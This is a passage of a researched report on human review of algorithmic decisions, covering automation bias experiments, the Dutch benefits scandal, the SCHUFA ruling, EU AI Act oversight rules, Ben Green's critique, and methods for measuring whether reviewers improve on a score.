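These settings differ most clearly in how much independent information reviewers had. Admissions officers read recommendation letters that neither model had used, and Allegheny's screeners had the caller's account when the fault corrupted their scores. The physicians in the heart-sound experiment had little besides the recording, which the AI had supposedly analysed too, so they had no further evidence to settle a disagreement with it. This difference could explain the results, but the studies differ in many other ways, and none randomly varied how much information reviewers had. Schlicker and colleagues could test the explanation by giving some physicians the patient's symptoms and vital signs.

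Reviewers also seem to resist the AI more when a case is clear or the stakes are high. In the veterinary study, radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start reported 76% of the non-critical findings it flagged, compared with 65% for those who judged first. For critical findings, the figures were 67% and 65%. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) found that people followed wrong AI answers in 15.6% of all trials, but in 11.4% after the researchers excluded ambiguous images. The figure fell to 7.8% when they replaced the original labels with an independent radiologist's, so some of the apparent overreliance came from doubtful labels. However, even though Agudo and colleagues used obvious cases in their second experiment, most participants gave at least one wrong verdict when the AI was wrong.

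The way an organisation presents a score probably matters too. The university called its score a rough guide, while the physicians were told that their AI was 96% accurate and the mammography readers first saw theirs get ten cases right. Agudo and colleagues describe RisCanvi, a more directive system used in Catalonia to estimate whether prisoners will reoffend. Officials confirm or change its rating. They disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, although 18% of the prisoners it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. The 3.2% covers all ratings, so it does not show how often officials question a high one.

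Experience helped the mammography readers but made no difference in the heart-sound experiment. But *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) cites research in which experienced radiologists were more likely than novices to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis. The paper also notes that physicians often never learn whether a diagnosis was right, so it is hard for them to tell whether they are accepting bad advice or rejecting good advice.

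Suspicion of AI can do similar harm. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, radiologists acting as second readers had about twice the odds of overturning a wrong opinion when it came from an AI rather than a colleague. Final decisions were still somewhat less accurate when the AI read first, because the AI had made more mistakes for them to correct.

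## Dutch benefits, German credit scores and the legal tests of human involvement

Unlike participants in the experiments, who could see the advice they were supposed to check, Dutch officials who reviewed benefit applications between 2013 and 2019 saw neither the risk score that had flagged an application nor the reasons for it. Their work became part of a scandal that brought down the Dutch government. Their reviews are a hard case for laws that rely on human review, because an official did decide every flagged application.

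### A readable scorecard that reviewers never saw

The Dutch benefits office, then part of the tax authority, built its risk classification model in 2013 for rent and childcare benefits. The country's data-protection regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, investigated the model and published its findings in July 2020 in *Belastingdienst/Toeslagen De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*. Staff trained the model on past applications that officials had found correct or incorrect, using several dozen indicators such as the distance between a family's home and the childcare centre. Training produced a scorecard that gave each indicator a number of points, and an application's total became a risk score between 0 and 1. In principle, officials checked every application that scored above 0.8, and then the highest-scoring of the rest.

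Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) calls the model a black box with a self-learning algorithm. It was a black box to the officials, but only because the office did not give them an explanation. The model was much simpler than a deep network. Anyone with the May 2018 scorecard, for example, could see that the nationality indicator was worth either 8 points or minus 1.

The finance ministry told parliament in its *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2021) that the officials checked each selected application against the legal requirements and asked the family for documents if something seemed wrong.

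Hiding a score can be reasonable, as when the San Francisco hospital withheld Mirai's scores from radiologists to limit automation bias. But the Dutch officials still knew that the system had selected the application, and they could not discount that selection without knowing the reason for it. If a parent scored high because the childcare centre was far from home, for example, an official who knew this could have asked whether the centre was close to the parent's work.

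The ministry later tried a different approach on 500 rent-benefit applications. It used simple rules to flag oddities, such as a rent that changed three times in quick succession. The official knew why an application had been flagged and told the applicant.

### What happened to flagged families

Amnesty International reports that families selected for review had their benefits suspended immediately. The ministry says instead that families already receiving a benefit kept the old amount while officials reviewed the increase they had asked for. The tax authority also described a delay in paying the new amount, in a statement quoted in the regulator's investigation. New applicants, however, received nothing during the review, which sometimes took months, and the ministry acknowledges that this could cause them financial trouble.

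The review itself could do far more damage. According to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022), until the end of 2019 officials applied the law so strictly that they could stop and reclaim a childcare benefit because some information was missing or a parent had not paid a small part of their own contribution. Amnesty International describes parents who had to repay tens of thousands of euros. If the authority had labelled a parent a fraudster and the debt exceeded €3,000, it assumed intent or gross negligence by default, and the parent could no longer repay in instalments.

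*Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), an official study, reports that the model selected nearly 93,000 applications, about 67,000 for rent benefit and 26,000 for childcare benefit. Officials reduced or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70% of them. Applicants lodged 3,700 objections and 334 court appeals.

The rate of 60 to 70% counts officials' corrections, some of which were wrong, so it is not a reliable positive predictive value. The ministry admits that officials wrongly cut benefits when the office had failed to record a family's documents properly. The office also used reviewed applications as new training examples, so a mistaken correction could train the model to classify similar applications as incorrect. Adding some randomly chosen applications should have helped, but officials presumably judged those by the same strict rules.

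The 2024 study also examined whether officials treated families selected by the model more harshly than others, and found no sign that they did. In its sample of childcare cases, officials sent reminders to 71 of the 221 model-selected families who had not fully answered a request for documents, and to 14 of 197 such families in the comparison group. But the office also regarded the comparison group as high-risk, because those families received large benefits, and the comparison group for rent benefit was unsuitable. The researchers deliberately did not judge whether any decision was right. The study therefore suggests that officials were strict with everyone they checked, and that the model's main effect was to determine whom they checked.

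The model was only part of the scandal. Of the roughly 80,000 people it selected, about 5,500 are officially recognized as victims, while Amnesty International puts the total affected in the tens of thousands. Staff also singled out groups without using the model. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaian nationals, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality.

### A pattern across 79,000 people

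The office evaluated the model's technical performance, the handling of cases and the money recovered. The Ministerie van Financiën concedes that the office did not properly examine whom the model was selecting until the end of 2019. A later analysis compared about 79,000 people whom officials had reviewed to all recipients of the benefits. People who were single, had low incomes or lacked Dutch nationality were over-represented among those reviewed.

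Some of this imbalance has an innocent explanation. People with low incomes receive the largest benefits, so more money is at stake in their applications. The ministry still said it could not rule out bias. An official looking at one family's file could not have noticed the imbalance.

The regulator found the use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. The office had already removed the indicator from the childcare model in October 2018, because retraining had shown that it no longer helped to predict errors. The office might have kept the indicator if it had still helped, so retraining was no substitute for asking whether the office should use nationality at all.

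### When a credit score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. A company might try to avoid this restriction by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023 with its ruling in *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually known as the Schufa case.

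SCHUFA is a German credit agency that gives people scores for how likely they are to meet their payment commitments and passes the scores to lenders. Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* describes the case of a consumer whose credit application had failed because of his score. The consumer asked for information about how the scoring worked and for his data to be deleted. A German administrative court then asked the Court of Justice whether producing the score was itself an automated decision.

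Verfassungsblog (2023) sets out the three conditions in Article 22: there must be a decision about an individual, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects.

SCHUFA clearly produced its scores automatically. Refusing credit was also clearly serious enough, since the GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The difficulty was that SCHUFA only supplied the score, and the lender decided whether to grant the loan.

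The Court resolved this by looking at how lenders used the score. TLT's *SCHUFA case CJEU rules on scope of Article 22* reports the German court's findings that lenders drew "strongly" on it and that a poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases". The score had therefore largely decided the outcome before the lender acted. Under the resulting rule, quoted in *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen (CJEU)*, producing the score is an automated decision where a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or terminate a contract.

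Borrowers would have been worse off if only the lender's refusal had counted as a decision. SCHUFA would have had no decision to explain, and the lender would have had to explain a model it did not have. According to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions*, the Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if the borrower never objects. The rule does not depend on the kind of model, so it would also cover a score from a deep network.

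The rule has a weakness, because agreement rates, like override rates, do not show how carefully anyone reviewed a case. A lender who studied every application might still agree with a very accurate score almost every time. The "draws strongly" test could be better if courts also asked what the lender examined before agreeing.

It is also uncertain how the rule would apply to the Dutch model. The officials never saw the score, so they could hardly have drawn strongly on it when they cut a benefit. But the office held back payments as soon as the model selected an application, before any official looked at it. A family that waited months for money could argue that the hold was itself an automated decision. A court would have to decide whether the delay was serious enough for the rule to apply.

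### The tests in law and guidance

Three texts go further than the Schufa ruling in describing what a human reviewer must be able to do. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems and is aimed mainly at the companies that build them. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the duties for these systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires a system to be provided in a form that lets reviewers understand its limits, monitor how it works and remain aware of automation bias (official text, European Commission, *Article 14*). Reviewers must also be able to interpret the output, reject or reverse it, and stop the system, as summarised in The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.14*. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

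*Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft by the Dutch regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, explains what would satisfy the GDPR. It gives organisations questions to consider but warns them against using the draft as a checklist.

Under Article 22A of the UK's version of the GDPR, a decision is now solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement". The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British privacy regulator, interprets the phrase in *Meaningful human involvement*, a report on recruitment software.

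| What the reviewer needs | AI Act, Article 14 | Dutch draft guidance | ICO's reading of Article 22A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Ability to understand the system's limits and interpret its output | Competence and training | Competence to alter the decision |
| Information | Enough to interpret the output | All relevant facts, including some the algorithm lacks | Enough to weigh up each candidate |
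| Time | No requirement | Attention to workload and timing | No minimum, but concern about high volumes |
| Authority | Power to reject or reverse the output and stop the system | Power to go against the algorithm | Power to change the decision before it takes effect |
| Independence | Awareness of automation bias | Room for the reviewer's own judgement | More than simply applying the score |

The texts agree most closely on authority, the easiest element to put in a job description. But the Polish employment advisers described earlier were allowed to override their system and seldom felt free to. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens gives an example of similar pressure, in which an insurer's agent tells reviewers not to decide in customers' favour too often.

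The Dutch guidance and Article 14 differ more in their requirements on information. One question in the Dutch guidance is whether reviewers have more information than the algorithm and, if not, whether they could get it. In one of its examples, an algorithm marks a warehouse worker as an underperformer for clocking in late, and the reviewer sees that the worker had a dentist's appointment. This is independent information of the kind that seemed to help Allegheny's screeners. Article 14 concentrates on helping reviewers understand the system, which would not have revealed the appointment.

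According to the Dutch guidance, organisations should be able to arrange meaningful review for simple rule-based systems, but machine learning can make it hard to see how a result came about. According to a footnote, new techniques may eventually give reviewers enough insight into neural networks. The morphs and saliency maps in earlier sections have not yet given individual reviewers that insight.

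Article 14 does little to secure independence. It requires builders to enable reviewers to "remain aware" of automation bias, but people can know about the bias and still defer. The Act is much stricter about identifying people from biometric data such as their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, and *EU AI Act human oversight* stresses that a countersignature is not enough. Some uses in policing, migration and border control are exempt. Each reviewer can check a face match without trusting the system, by comparing the two faces. Reviewers of a heart-tracing score would have no such way to check it, so a second signature would add little.

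None of these texts requires an organisation to prove that its reviewers improve decisions, which is part of the European Data Protection Supervisor's definition of meaningful oversight.

### How British employers reviewed job applicants

The ICO's evidence suggested that many managers using recruitment software were unlikely to look at low-scoring candidates at all. Most employers still thought the software only supported their decisions, because a manager reviewed the scores and chose who went forward.

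In the ICO's case study, software marks each candidate red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review everyone and can open every candidate's answers. In practice, the manager studies the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones, and rejects the red ones after a glance. The ICO concludes that the rejections are solely automated, even though a person clicked to reject each candidate.

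The same manager, with the same authority and information, reviewed one candidate properly and rubber-stamped another, so an organisation cannot describe a whole process as having human review. The candidates who most need someone to notice a mistake in their score are also the least likely to get a careful review. The Dutch office, by contrast, approved low-risk applications automatically and sent high-risk ones to officials, so the people facing a loss did get a review.

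British employers may make solely automated decisions, without meaningful human involvement, if they apply the legal safeguards. This at least lets an employer admit that nobody reads most applications. In a survey quoted by the ICO, 37% of 1,000 recruitment and personnel professionals said they had fully automated their rejections.

### Green's case against requiring human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan argues that such policies can do harm even when organisations obey them. Green examined 41 laws, proposals, guidelines and other documents. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, fourteen emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input.

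His argument starts with whether people can do what the policies ask of them:

1. A ban on solely automated decisions protects few people. Courts and welfare agencies usually have a person make the final decision anyway, and an organisation can escape the ban by adding a token reviewer.
2. Discretion does not reliably correct errors. People are poor at telling good algorithmic advice from bad, so they often follow it when it is wrong and override it when it is right. American judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.
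3. Calling for "meaningful" oversight does not solve this. The policies want reviewers who can disagree with the algorithm, understand it and avoid relying on it. But most reviewers can already disagree, explanations can increase trust in wrong advice, and automation bias persists even after training.
4. If people cannot provide the protection, a policy that assumes they can gives the public a false sense of security. Agencies can then adopt tools that they would otherwise have had to fix or abandon.
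5. Such a policy also moves the blame. When the tool causes harm, leaders and vendors can point to the employee who was supposed to catch the mistake.

Green illustrates the fourth step with a 2016 case in which Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing. The court worried about errors and bias, so it required a written warning and relied on judges' discretion. It upheld the defendant's sentence partly because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green sees a contradiction here, because the score is useless if it isn't allowed to change any sentence, and it needs to be trustworthy in its own right if it does.

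Green's example for the fifth step is the wrongful arrest of a Black man in Detroit after a false facial-recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed the police investigation, and so did the police chief, who had said the technology was wrong 96% of the time. He argues that the chief and the companies were more responsible than the detective because they had put the system into use.

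### His alternative

Green proposes that an agency should have to justify an algorithm before using it. The agency would first check whether the use is unacceptable no matter how accurate the tool is, as he believes police use of facial recognition is. It would then consider how much the decision depends on individual judgement and how trustworthy the algorithm is.

An algorithm could do most of the decision-making if it is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion. People should decide alone if the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy. In the remaining cases people should decide by default, and an agency could add the algorithm only if research showed that it improved their decisions. The agency would run experiments with lay people and then with the professionals who would use the tool, and it would keep monitoring those professionals after launch.

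The agency would also have to publish its case and get approval from the public or an elected body. Green models this on an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's consent before they use surveillance technology.

### Replies to Green

The claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is too broad. Green himself notes that Allegheny's screeners overrode many errors, though he treats them as an exception. The Colorado trial, published three years after his article, also gives some evidence against the claim. The results better fit the narrower claim that people are poor at checking a score when, unlike these child-protection workers, they have little independent information.

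His evidence that judges detained more people than the tool recommended does not by itself show that they chose the wrong people. Judges also treated Black defendants more harshly than others with the same scores, which is more troubling because it is harder to explain by legitimate information that only the judge had.

The claim about legitimacy is harder to test. Green shows that agencies cite human review when they defend their tools, but not that they would have dropped those tools without it. The Dutch case partly supports the claim. The government told parliament in 2022 that the model had made no automatic decisions about entitlement because officials always made them. This was true, but it did not help families who lost their benefits over a missing document. The entire cabinet resigned, however, so the blame did not stay with the officials.

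Another reply is that oversight depends on relations among the people around a system and should not be judged by what one reviewer can do alone. A reviewer may need a manager who accepts overrides, a data specialist who listens to complaints about odd scores, and an applicant who can correct the file. After the scandal, the Ministerie van Financiën wrote that data specialists and reviewers needed a proper way to exchange information, because reviewers' experience could help improve a model. But Dutch officials who did not know why the model had selected a family had little to tell the data specialists.

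This reply is less opposed to Green than it seems. He uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm gives a result, and he contrasts it with institutional oversight. Someone who stresses managers, specialists and applicants is describing part of an institution. The remaining disagreement is that Green wants evidence that the arrangement works before an agency may use the tool, while a defender of relational oversight might let people develop the arrangement as they use the tool. Green's order seems safer for tools that can lead to a family losing its income.

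His faith in public approval is more doubtful. Dutch politicians had pushed the benefits office to pursue fraud from 2011 onwards, and the pressure grew in 2013 after the discovery of a gang that used Bulgarians' names to claim benefits. An elected body voting on the model that year might well have approved it with the nationality indicator. The requirement to test the tool and its reviewers beforehand would probably have protected families better than a vote.

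### Does any test require pattern review?

The tests in the GDPR and its British counterpart concern how an organisation reached a decision about one person. The Dutch office could have shown officials every score and reason and given them plenty of time without ever counting how many single parents or foreigners the model selected. In its investigation, the ICO looked for patterns in managers' behaviour across many candidates, but its report did not examine what the software had learned.

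Article 14 comes closer, because it requires that reviewers be able to monitor a system for "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance", which would be hard to do from single cases. Other articles of the AI Act require builders to examine their data for bias and to monitor systems after sale. A company meeting these duties could discover that its mammogram score responds to biopsy clips. But it could probably also meet them by tracking error rates, which might look normal as long as the clips still predicted cancer.

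The Dutch guidance covers testing and monitoring, and Green proposes that agencies publish evidence of accuracy and fairness and track overrides for racial disparities. These are forms of pattern review, but they are designed to find known kinds of fault. None of these texts requires anyone to find out what a model responds to in general, as the heart researchers did with their morphs.

The Dutch regulator, applying rules on data protection and discrimination, exposed the model's use of nationality. It obtained eight of the model's scorecards and found nationality listed on several of them. The model also used the age of a person's citizen service number, which escaped public attention for longer. The office had included this harmless-sounding indicator to estimate how long someone had lived in the Netherlands. The Ministerie van Financiën acknowledged the indicator's link to nationality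 only in 2022, after analysing whom the model selected. A regulator inspecting a deep network would find no list of indicators, so it would have to start by analysing whom the network selects.

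## How to measure whether a reviewer adds anything to a score

To measure whether reviewers improve decisions, an organisation has to find out what they knew that the score did not reflect, how they used that knowledge, and how the cases turned out.

### When a reviewer can improve a decision

Let Y be the outcome, S the score and H the reviewer's own evidence about the case, such as a caller's account or a second scan. P(Y | S) is the probability of the bad outcome given the score alone. P(Y | S, H) is the probability given the score and the evidence together. Review can improve decisions only if both of these conditions hold:

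1. In some cases, P(Y | S, H) differs from P(Y | S) by enough to change the best action.
2. The reviewer uses H well.

How far the reviewer's evidence must lower the risk to justify rejecting a flag depends on how bad each kind of error is. If missing a real case is 20 times as bad as acting on a false alarm, acting is the better choice whenever the risk is above 1 in 21, or about 4.8%. If a flagged case has a risk of 10% and the reviewer's evidence lowers it to 7%, the reviewer has learned something but should still act. If the evidence lowers it to 2%, the reviewer should reject the flag.

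When the score already contains everything in H, the two probabilities are equal and even a skilled reviewer cannot help. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) similarly argues that a more accurate model may barely help an expert if the improvement comes from information the expert already has. The framework also covers cases where two pieces of information are worth more together than separately. For example, knowing that a defendant had an emergency operation last year helps a judge mainly if the judge also knows that the score counted the hearing the defendant missed that day.

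Reviewers with excellent evidence can still fail to use it. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model a decision-maker who treats the algorithm's recommendation as a default and is reluctant to depart from it. For example, a doctor who fears the consequences of deviating from recommended procedure may follow a flag despite knowing it is wrong.

### Two reviewers who each reject 830 flags

In an invented example, a model flags 1,000 cases, of which 100 are real. One reviewer has an independent check that confirms 80% of the real cases and clears 90% of the others. A second reviewer has no further evidence and rejects flags at random. Each rejects 830 flags. The last row of the table counts each false alarm acted on as 1 and each real case rejected as 20.

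| | Reviewer with a check | Reviewer who guesses |
|---|---:|---:|
| Flags rejected | 830 | 830 |
| Real cases kept | 80 | 17 |
| False alarms kept | 90 | 153 |
| Share of kept flags that are real | 47% | 10% |
| Share of rejected flags that are real | 2.4% | 10% |
| Total cost of errors | 490 | 1,813 |

Acting on every flag would cost 900. Compared with that, the check cuts the cost by almost half and guessing doubles it. The override rate is 83% in both offices, so an auditor who saw only that rate could not tell the office that checks from the one that guesses.

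The value of the check also depends on how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm. If it were 50 times as bad, the reviewer should act whenever the risk was above about 2%. The cases that the check clears have a risk of 2.4%, so the reviewer should act on those too. The check would be as accurate as before but could no longer improve any decision.

### Testing for knowledge that the score lacks

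Reviewers rarely write down all their evidence, so researchers have to infer it from their decisions. Alur, Laine and colleagues devised a test that does this (*Auditing for Human Expertise*, 2023) and applied it to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. Doctors had to decide whether to admit each patient or send them home. The standard Glasgow-Blatchford score estimates the risk from nine facts, such as blood pressure and pulse. It leaves out others that a doctor might learn by asking, including whether the patient takes blood thinners.

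The test works as follows:

1. Find pairs of patients who are identical on all nine facts.
2. Count how many of the doctors' decisions were wrong, given what later happened.
3. In each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the two patients' decisions, then count the errors again.
4. Repeat the swapping many times. If the real decisions contain fewer errors than almost all the swapped versions, the doctors were probably using something beyond the nine facts.

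A swap changes the number of errors only if the doctors admitted one patient and discharged the other, and only one of the two turned out to need admission. Of 1,000 identical pairs, 44 met these conditions, and the doctors had admitted the right patient in 42 of them. With no further knowledge, they would have been right in about 22, so this is very strong evidence that they knew something that was not in the scorecard.

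Overall, the doctors did no better than the scorecard. They admitted 86% of patients, and 55% of their decisions were correct in hindsight. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have meant admitting 80% of patients and making the correct decision for 60%, while missing hardly any more of the patients who needed care. A reviewer can pass the test and still make worse decisions than a rule based on the score alone. The test shows that useful evidence exists, but someone still has to work out how to combine it with the score.

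For each case, an organisation needs the inputs to the score, the reviewer's decision and the outcome. It also needs many cases. With only 100 pairs, the doctors were right in five of the six that mattered, a result just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The test needs adapting for a deep network because no two heart tracings or mammograms are identical. Alur and colleagues note that the score can stand in for the inputs, so a hospital could pair patients with nearly the same score. A positive result could then mean either that the radiologist had information from outside the image or that the radiologist read the image better than the network did. Either advantage would improve decisions, but a better network could remove the second.

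Alur and colleagues also warn that the test does not account for decisions that change the outcome. If admission saves a patient's life, the admission can look needless in the records because the patient survived. They reduced this problem by counting urgent treatment in hospital as a bad outcome.

### How much the knowledge is worth

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, measure the size of the contribution. Applied to a reviewer, their definition is:

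value of H = R(S, H) − R(S)

R is the best average payoff an ideal decision-maker could achieve with the information in brackets. In the invented example, the best use of the score alone costs 900 per 1,000 flags, and adding the check lowers that to 490, so the check is worth 410. The random rejections are worth nothing, because an ideal decision-maker would ignore them.

In practice, analysts use the reviewer's decisions in place of H, because any information people use should eventually show up in what they decide. An analyst trains one model to predict the outcome from the score and another to predict it from the score and the reviewer's decision. The analyst then finds the best action under each model and compares the payoffs. The comparison needs the same records as the expertise test, plus an agreed penalty for each kind of error. Ideally, reviewers also record a judgement before they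 see the score, but few offices ask them to.

Guo and colleagues tried the method on chest X-rays, using blood tests as the outcome so that they did not have to treat the radiologists' opinions as the truth. The radiologists' reports added information to all five networks tested, and each network added information to the reports.

The method assumes ideal use of the information, so it gives an upper limit that real people can fall far below. In data on 5,524 people who tried to spot faked videos, an AI's predictions contained about 65% of the value of all the available information, and people's unaided judgements contained about 15%. The judgements people made after seeing the AI's predictions contained only about 30%, less than half the value of the predictions themselves.

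Guo and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 421 people estimated house prices with help from one of two equally accurate models. One model used two facts about each house that the participants could not interpret, so by the researchers' measure it had about twice as much to add to their judgement as the other. Yet it reduced people's errors by only 6.2 percentage points, compared with 6.0 for the other model. The gap widened to 6.9 against 5.3 when an explanation highlighted where the model had information that people lacked. The researchers built the difference between the models into the experiment, so it is a proof of concept and not evidence about hospitals or courts.

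### Outcomes that nobody sees

All these calculations require outcomes, but organisations often lack them for some cases, such as defendants jailed by a judge. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. The missing outcomes are the ones needed to check the judge's harshest decisions.

Where a harmless test exists, an organisation can use it to collect some of the missing outcomes. In the invented example, it could test a random sample of 200 of each reviewer's rejected flags. It would expect to find about 5 real cases among the flags rejected after a check and 20 among those rejected at random.

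Courts can randomise whether the judge sees the score, even though they cannot release people at random. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) did this with the Public Safety Assessment in Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges chose between demanding cash bail and releasing the defendant without a deposit.

The design works because the two groups of defendants are alike. An error is either a release that ends badly, which the court can see, or bail for someone who would have behaved, which it cannot. The number of unnecessary bail orders equals all bail orders minus those given to people who would have misbehaved. That last number is unknown, but it equals everyone who would have misbehaved minus the bad releases. Therefore:

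errors = 2 × bad releases + bail orders − everyone who would have misbehaved

Randomisation makes the final term the same in both groups, apart from chance, so it cancels out when researchers subtract one group's errors from the other's. Suppose that, per 1,000 defendants, judges with the score order bail 10 more times and make 10 fewer bad releases than judges without it. They have made 10 fewer errors, even though nobody knows how many errors either group made.

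In Dane County, judges went against the tool's recommendation in about 30% of cases when they had not seen it and about 25% when they had. Seeing it did not change their error rate. Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated how the tool would have done without a judge. The trial had no group in which the tool decided alone, so they could only calculate a range, but for missed hearings and violent offences the tool alone was clearly worse than the judges.

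Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about judges in a large mid-Atlantic city, who also used a points-based tool. They compared misconduct among the defendants each judge released with the misconduct they would expect if the tool had released the same number. To estimate what jailed defendants would have done, they relied on the court assigning cases to judges almost at random. Lenient judges release many people whom strict judges would jail, so the trend in misconduct from strict to lenient judges suggests what would happen if everyone below a given score went free. Without such a method, anywhere from 0 to 98% of the judges could be worse than the tool, depending on what one assumes about the jailed defendants.

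When judges overrode the tool, 90% of them did worse than it and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than they would have by overriding at random. Overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%.

In this real court, as in the invented example, the more and less accurate judges overrode the tool about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. The judges seem to have differed in how they used information that the tool lacked. In a survey, the less accurate judges gave much more importance to demographic factors such as race, and the more accurate ones to mental health, drug use and money. The less accurate judges also jailed more low-risk defendants after hearing that someone else had been arrested for a violent crime while on release.

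Part of the disagreement between the two studies may come from the threshold. The Dane County tool recommended bail in about 36% of cases, while judges who had not seen it ordered bail in 25%. Most defendants do not misbehave, so a stricter rule makes more errors even if it ranks people well. Angelova and colleagues removed this difference by holding the release rate fixed, which makes their comparison a better test of whether judges can tell who is risky. The Dane County comparison is closer to what would happen if a court always followed the tool's recommendations.

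### Planted errors and other routine checks

Few offices can run a trial, but most could test their reviewers with planted errors. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, propose such tests as one way to detect "fictional human oversight", meaning supervision by people who lack the practical capacity to judge independently. Their other indicators are the average time per case and how often reviewers override the system or escalate a case.

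*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) describes a protocol for checking AI judgements in science that an office could adapt. Someone independently establishes the right answer, keeps a verified copy, and then introduces a single known error. The protocol compares a neutral request for a judgement with an explicit instruction to look for errors. If reviewers find a wrong score only when told to look, they have the necessary evidence but do not normally use it. If they miss it both times, they may lack the evidence to find it.

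The office also has to count how often reviewers reject correct scores. The guessing reviewer in the example rejects 83% of scores, right or wrong, and so would "catch" 83% of planted false alarms, not far below the 90% caught by the reviewer with a check. But the guesser also wrongly rejects 83% of real cases, while the other reviewer wrongly rejects 20%. Small tests are unreliable because a reviewer who catches 10 of 20 planted errors might have a true catch rate anywhere from about 30% to 70%.

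Planted errors should include scores that are too low, since Allegheny's screeners corrected those more often than scores that were too high. The office must also stop decisions on planted cases before they affect anyone. Old cases are safest because their outcomes are known, but they may lack the live conversation that gives a reviewer independent information. If so, the test will underestimate what the reviewer adds.

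Agreements need checking as well. Kasneci and Kasneci point out that a reviewer who approves nearly everything may have an excellent model or may not be reviewing at all. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing a sample of agreements and asking reviewers to give reasons for agreeing as well as for disagreeing. Asking for both would have been useful in Douglas County, where caseworkers questioned only the scores they disliked. A colleague should audit each sampled case without seeing the score or the original decision, since otherwise both people may defer to the same score.

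Time per case is easy to record and can expose sham reviews, since nobody can read a forty-page file in thirty seconds. But a long review isn't necessarily a careful one, because the reviewer may have spent the time waiting for a computer or looking for reasons to agree with the score.

The most informative routine figure is how often the bad outcome occurs after an override. If the reviewer adds something to the score, then among cases with similar scores, the bad outcome should be rarer when the reviewer rejected the flag than when they accepted it. In the example, the bad outcome follows 2.4% of rejected flags and 47% of accepted flags for the reviewer with a check, and 10% of both for the guesser. The comparison is fair only if acting on a flag does not prevent or cause the recorded outcome.

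When the figures are poor, the framework by Gaube and colleagues can help an organisation find out why. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, and they list five conditions for it:

- The relevant information is available to the reviewer.
- The reviewer notices it.
- The reviewer interprets it correctly.
- The reviewer has the authority, skill and willingness to intervene.
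- A workable intervention exists.

The Dutch benefits officials lacked the information from the start, while Poland's employment advisers had formal authority but little freedom to use it. More training would have solved neither problem. Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring example, the template revealed a risk that two overseers would each leave a problem to the other. The exercise shows that the template can reveal gaps on paper, but it did not measure whether organisations that fill it in make better decisions.

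These checks take time, and EDPS guidance allows lighter oversight where less is at stake. Planted errors are unnecessary when an office uses a score to sort its post, but an office that uses one to stop a family's income has little excuse for omitting them.

### Do people and AI together beat the better of the two?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023, each of which measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, October 2026) is a much larger analysis, for which AI agents found and read the studies. It covers only generative AI, such as chatbots. The table gives Hedges' g, the difference in performance measured in standard deviations.

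| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---:|---:|
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

AI helped people, but on average a person and an AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Two almost entirely separate sets of studies show this, though the result varies among studies. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023. The 2026 analysis used only 171 of its 1,955 results for the comparison with the better partner, and the researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the agents' work.

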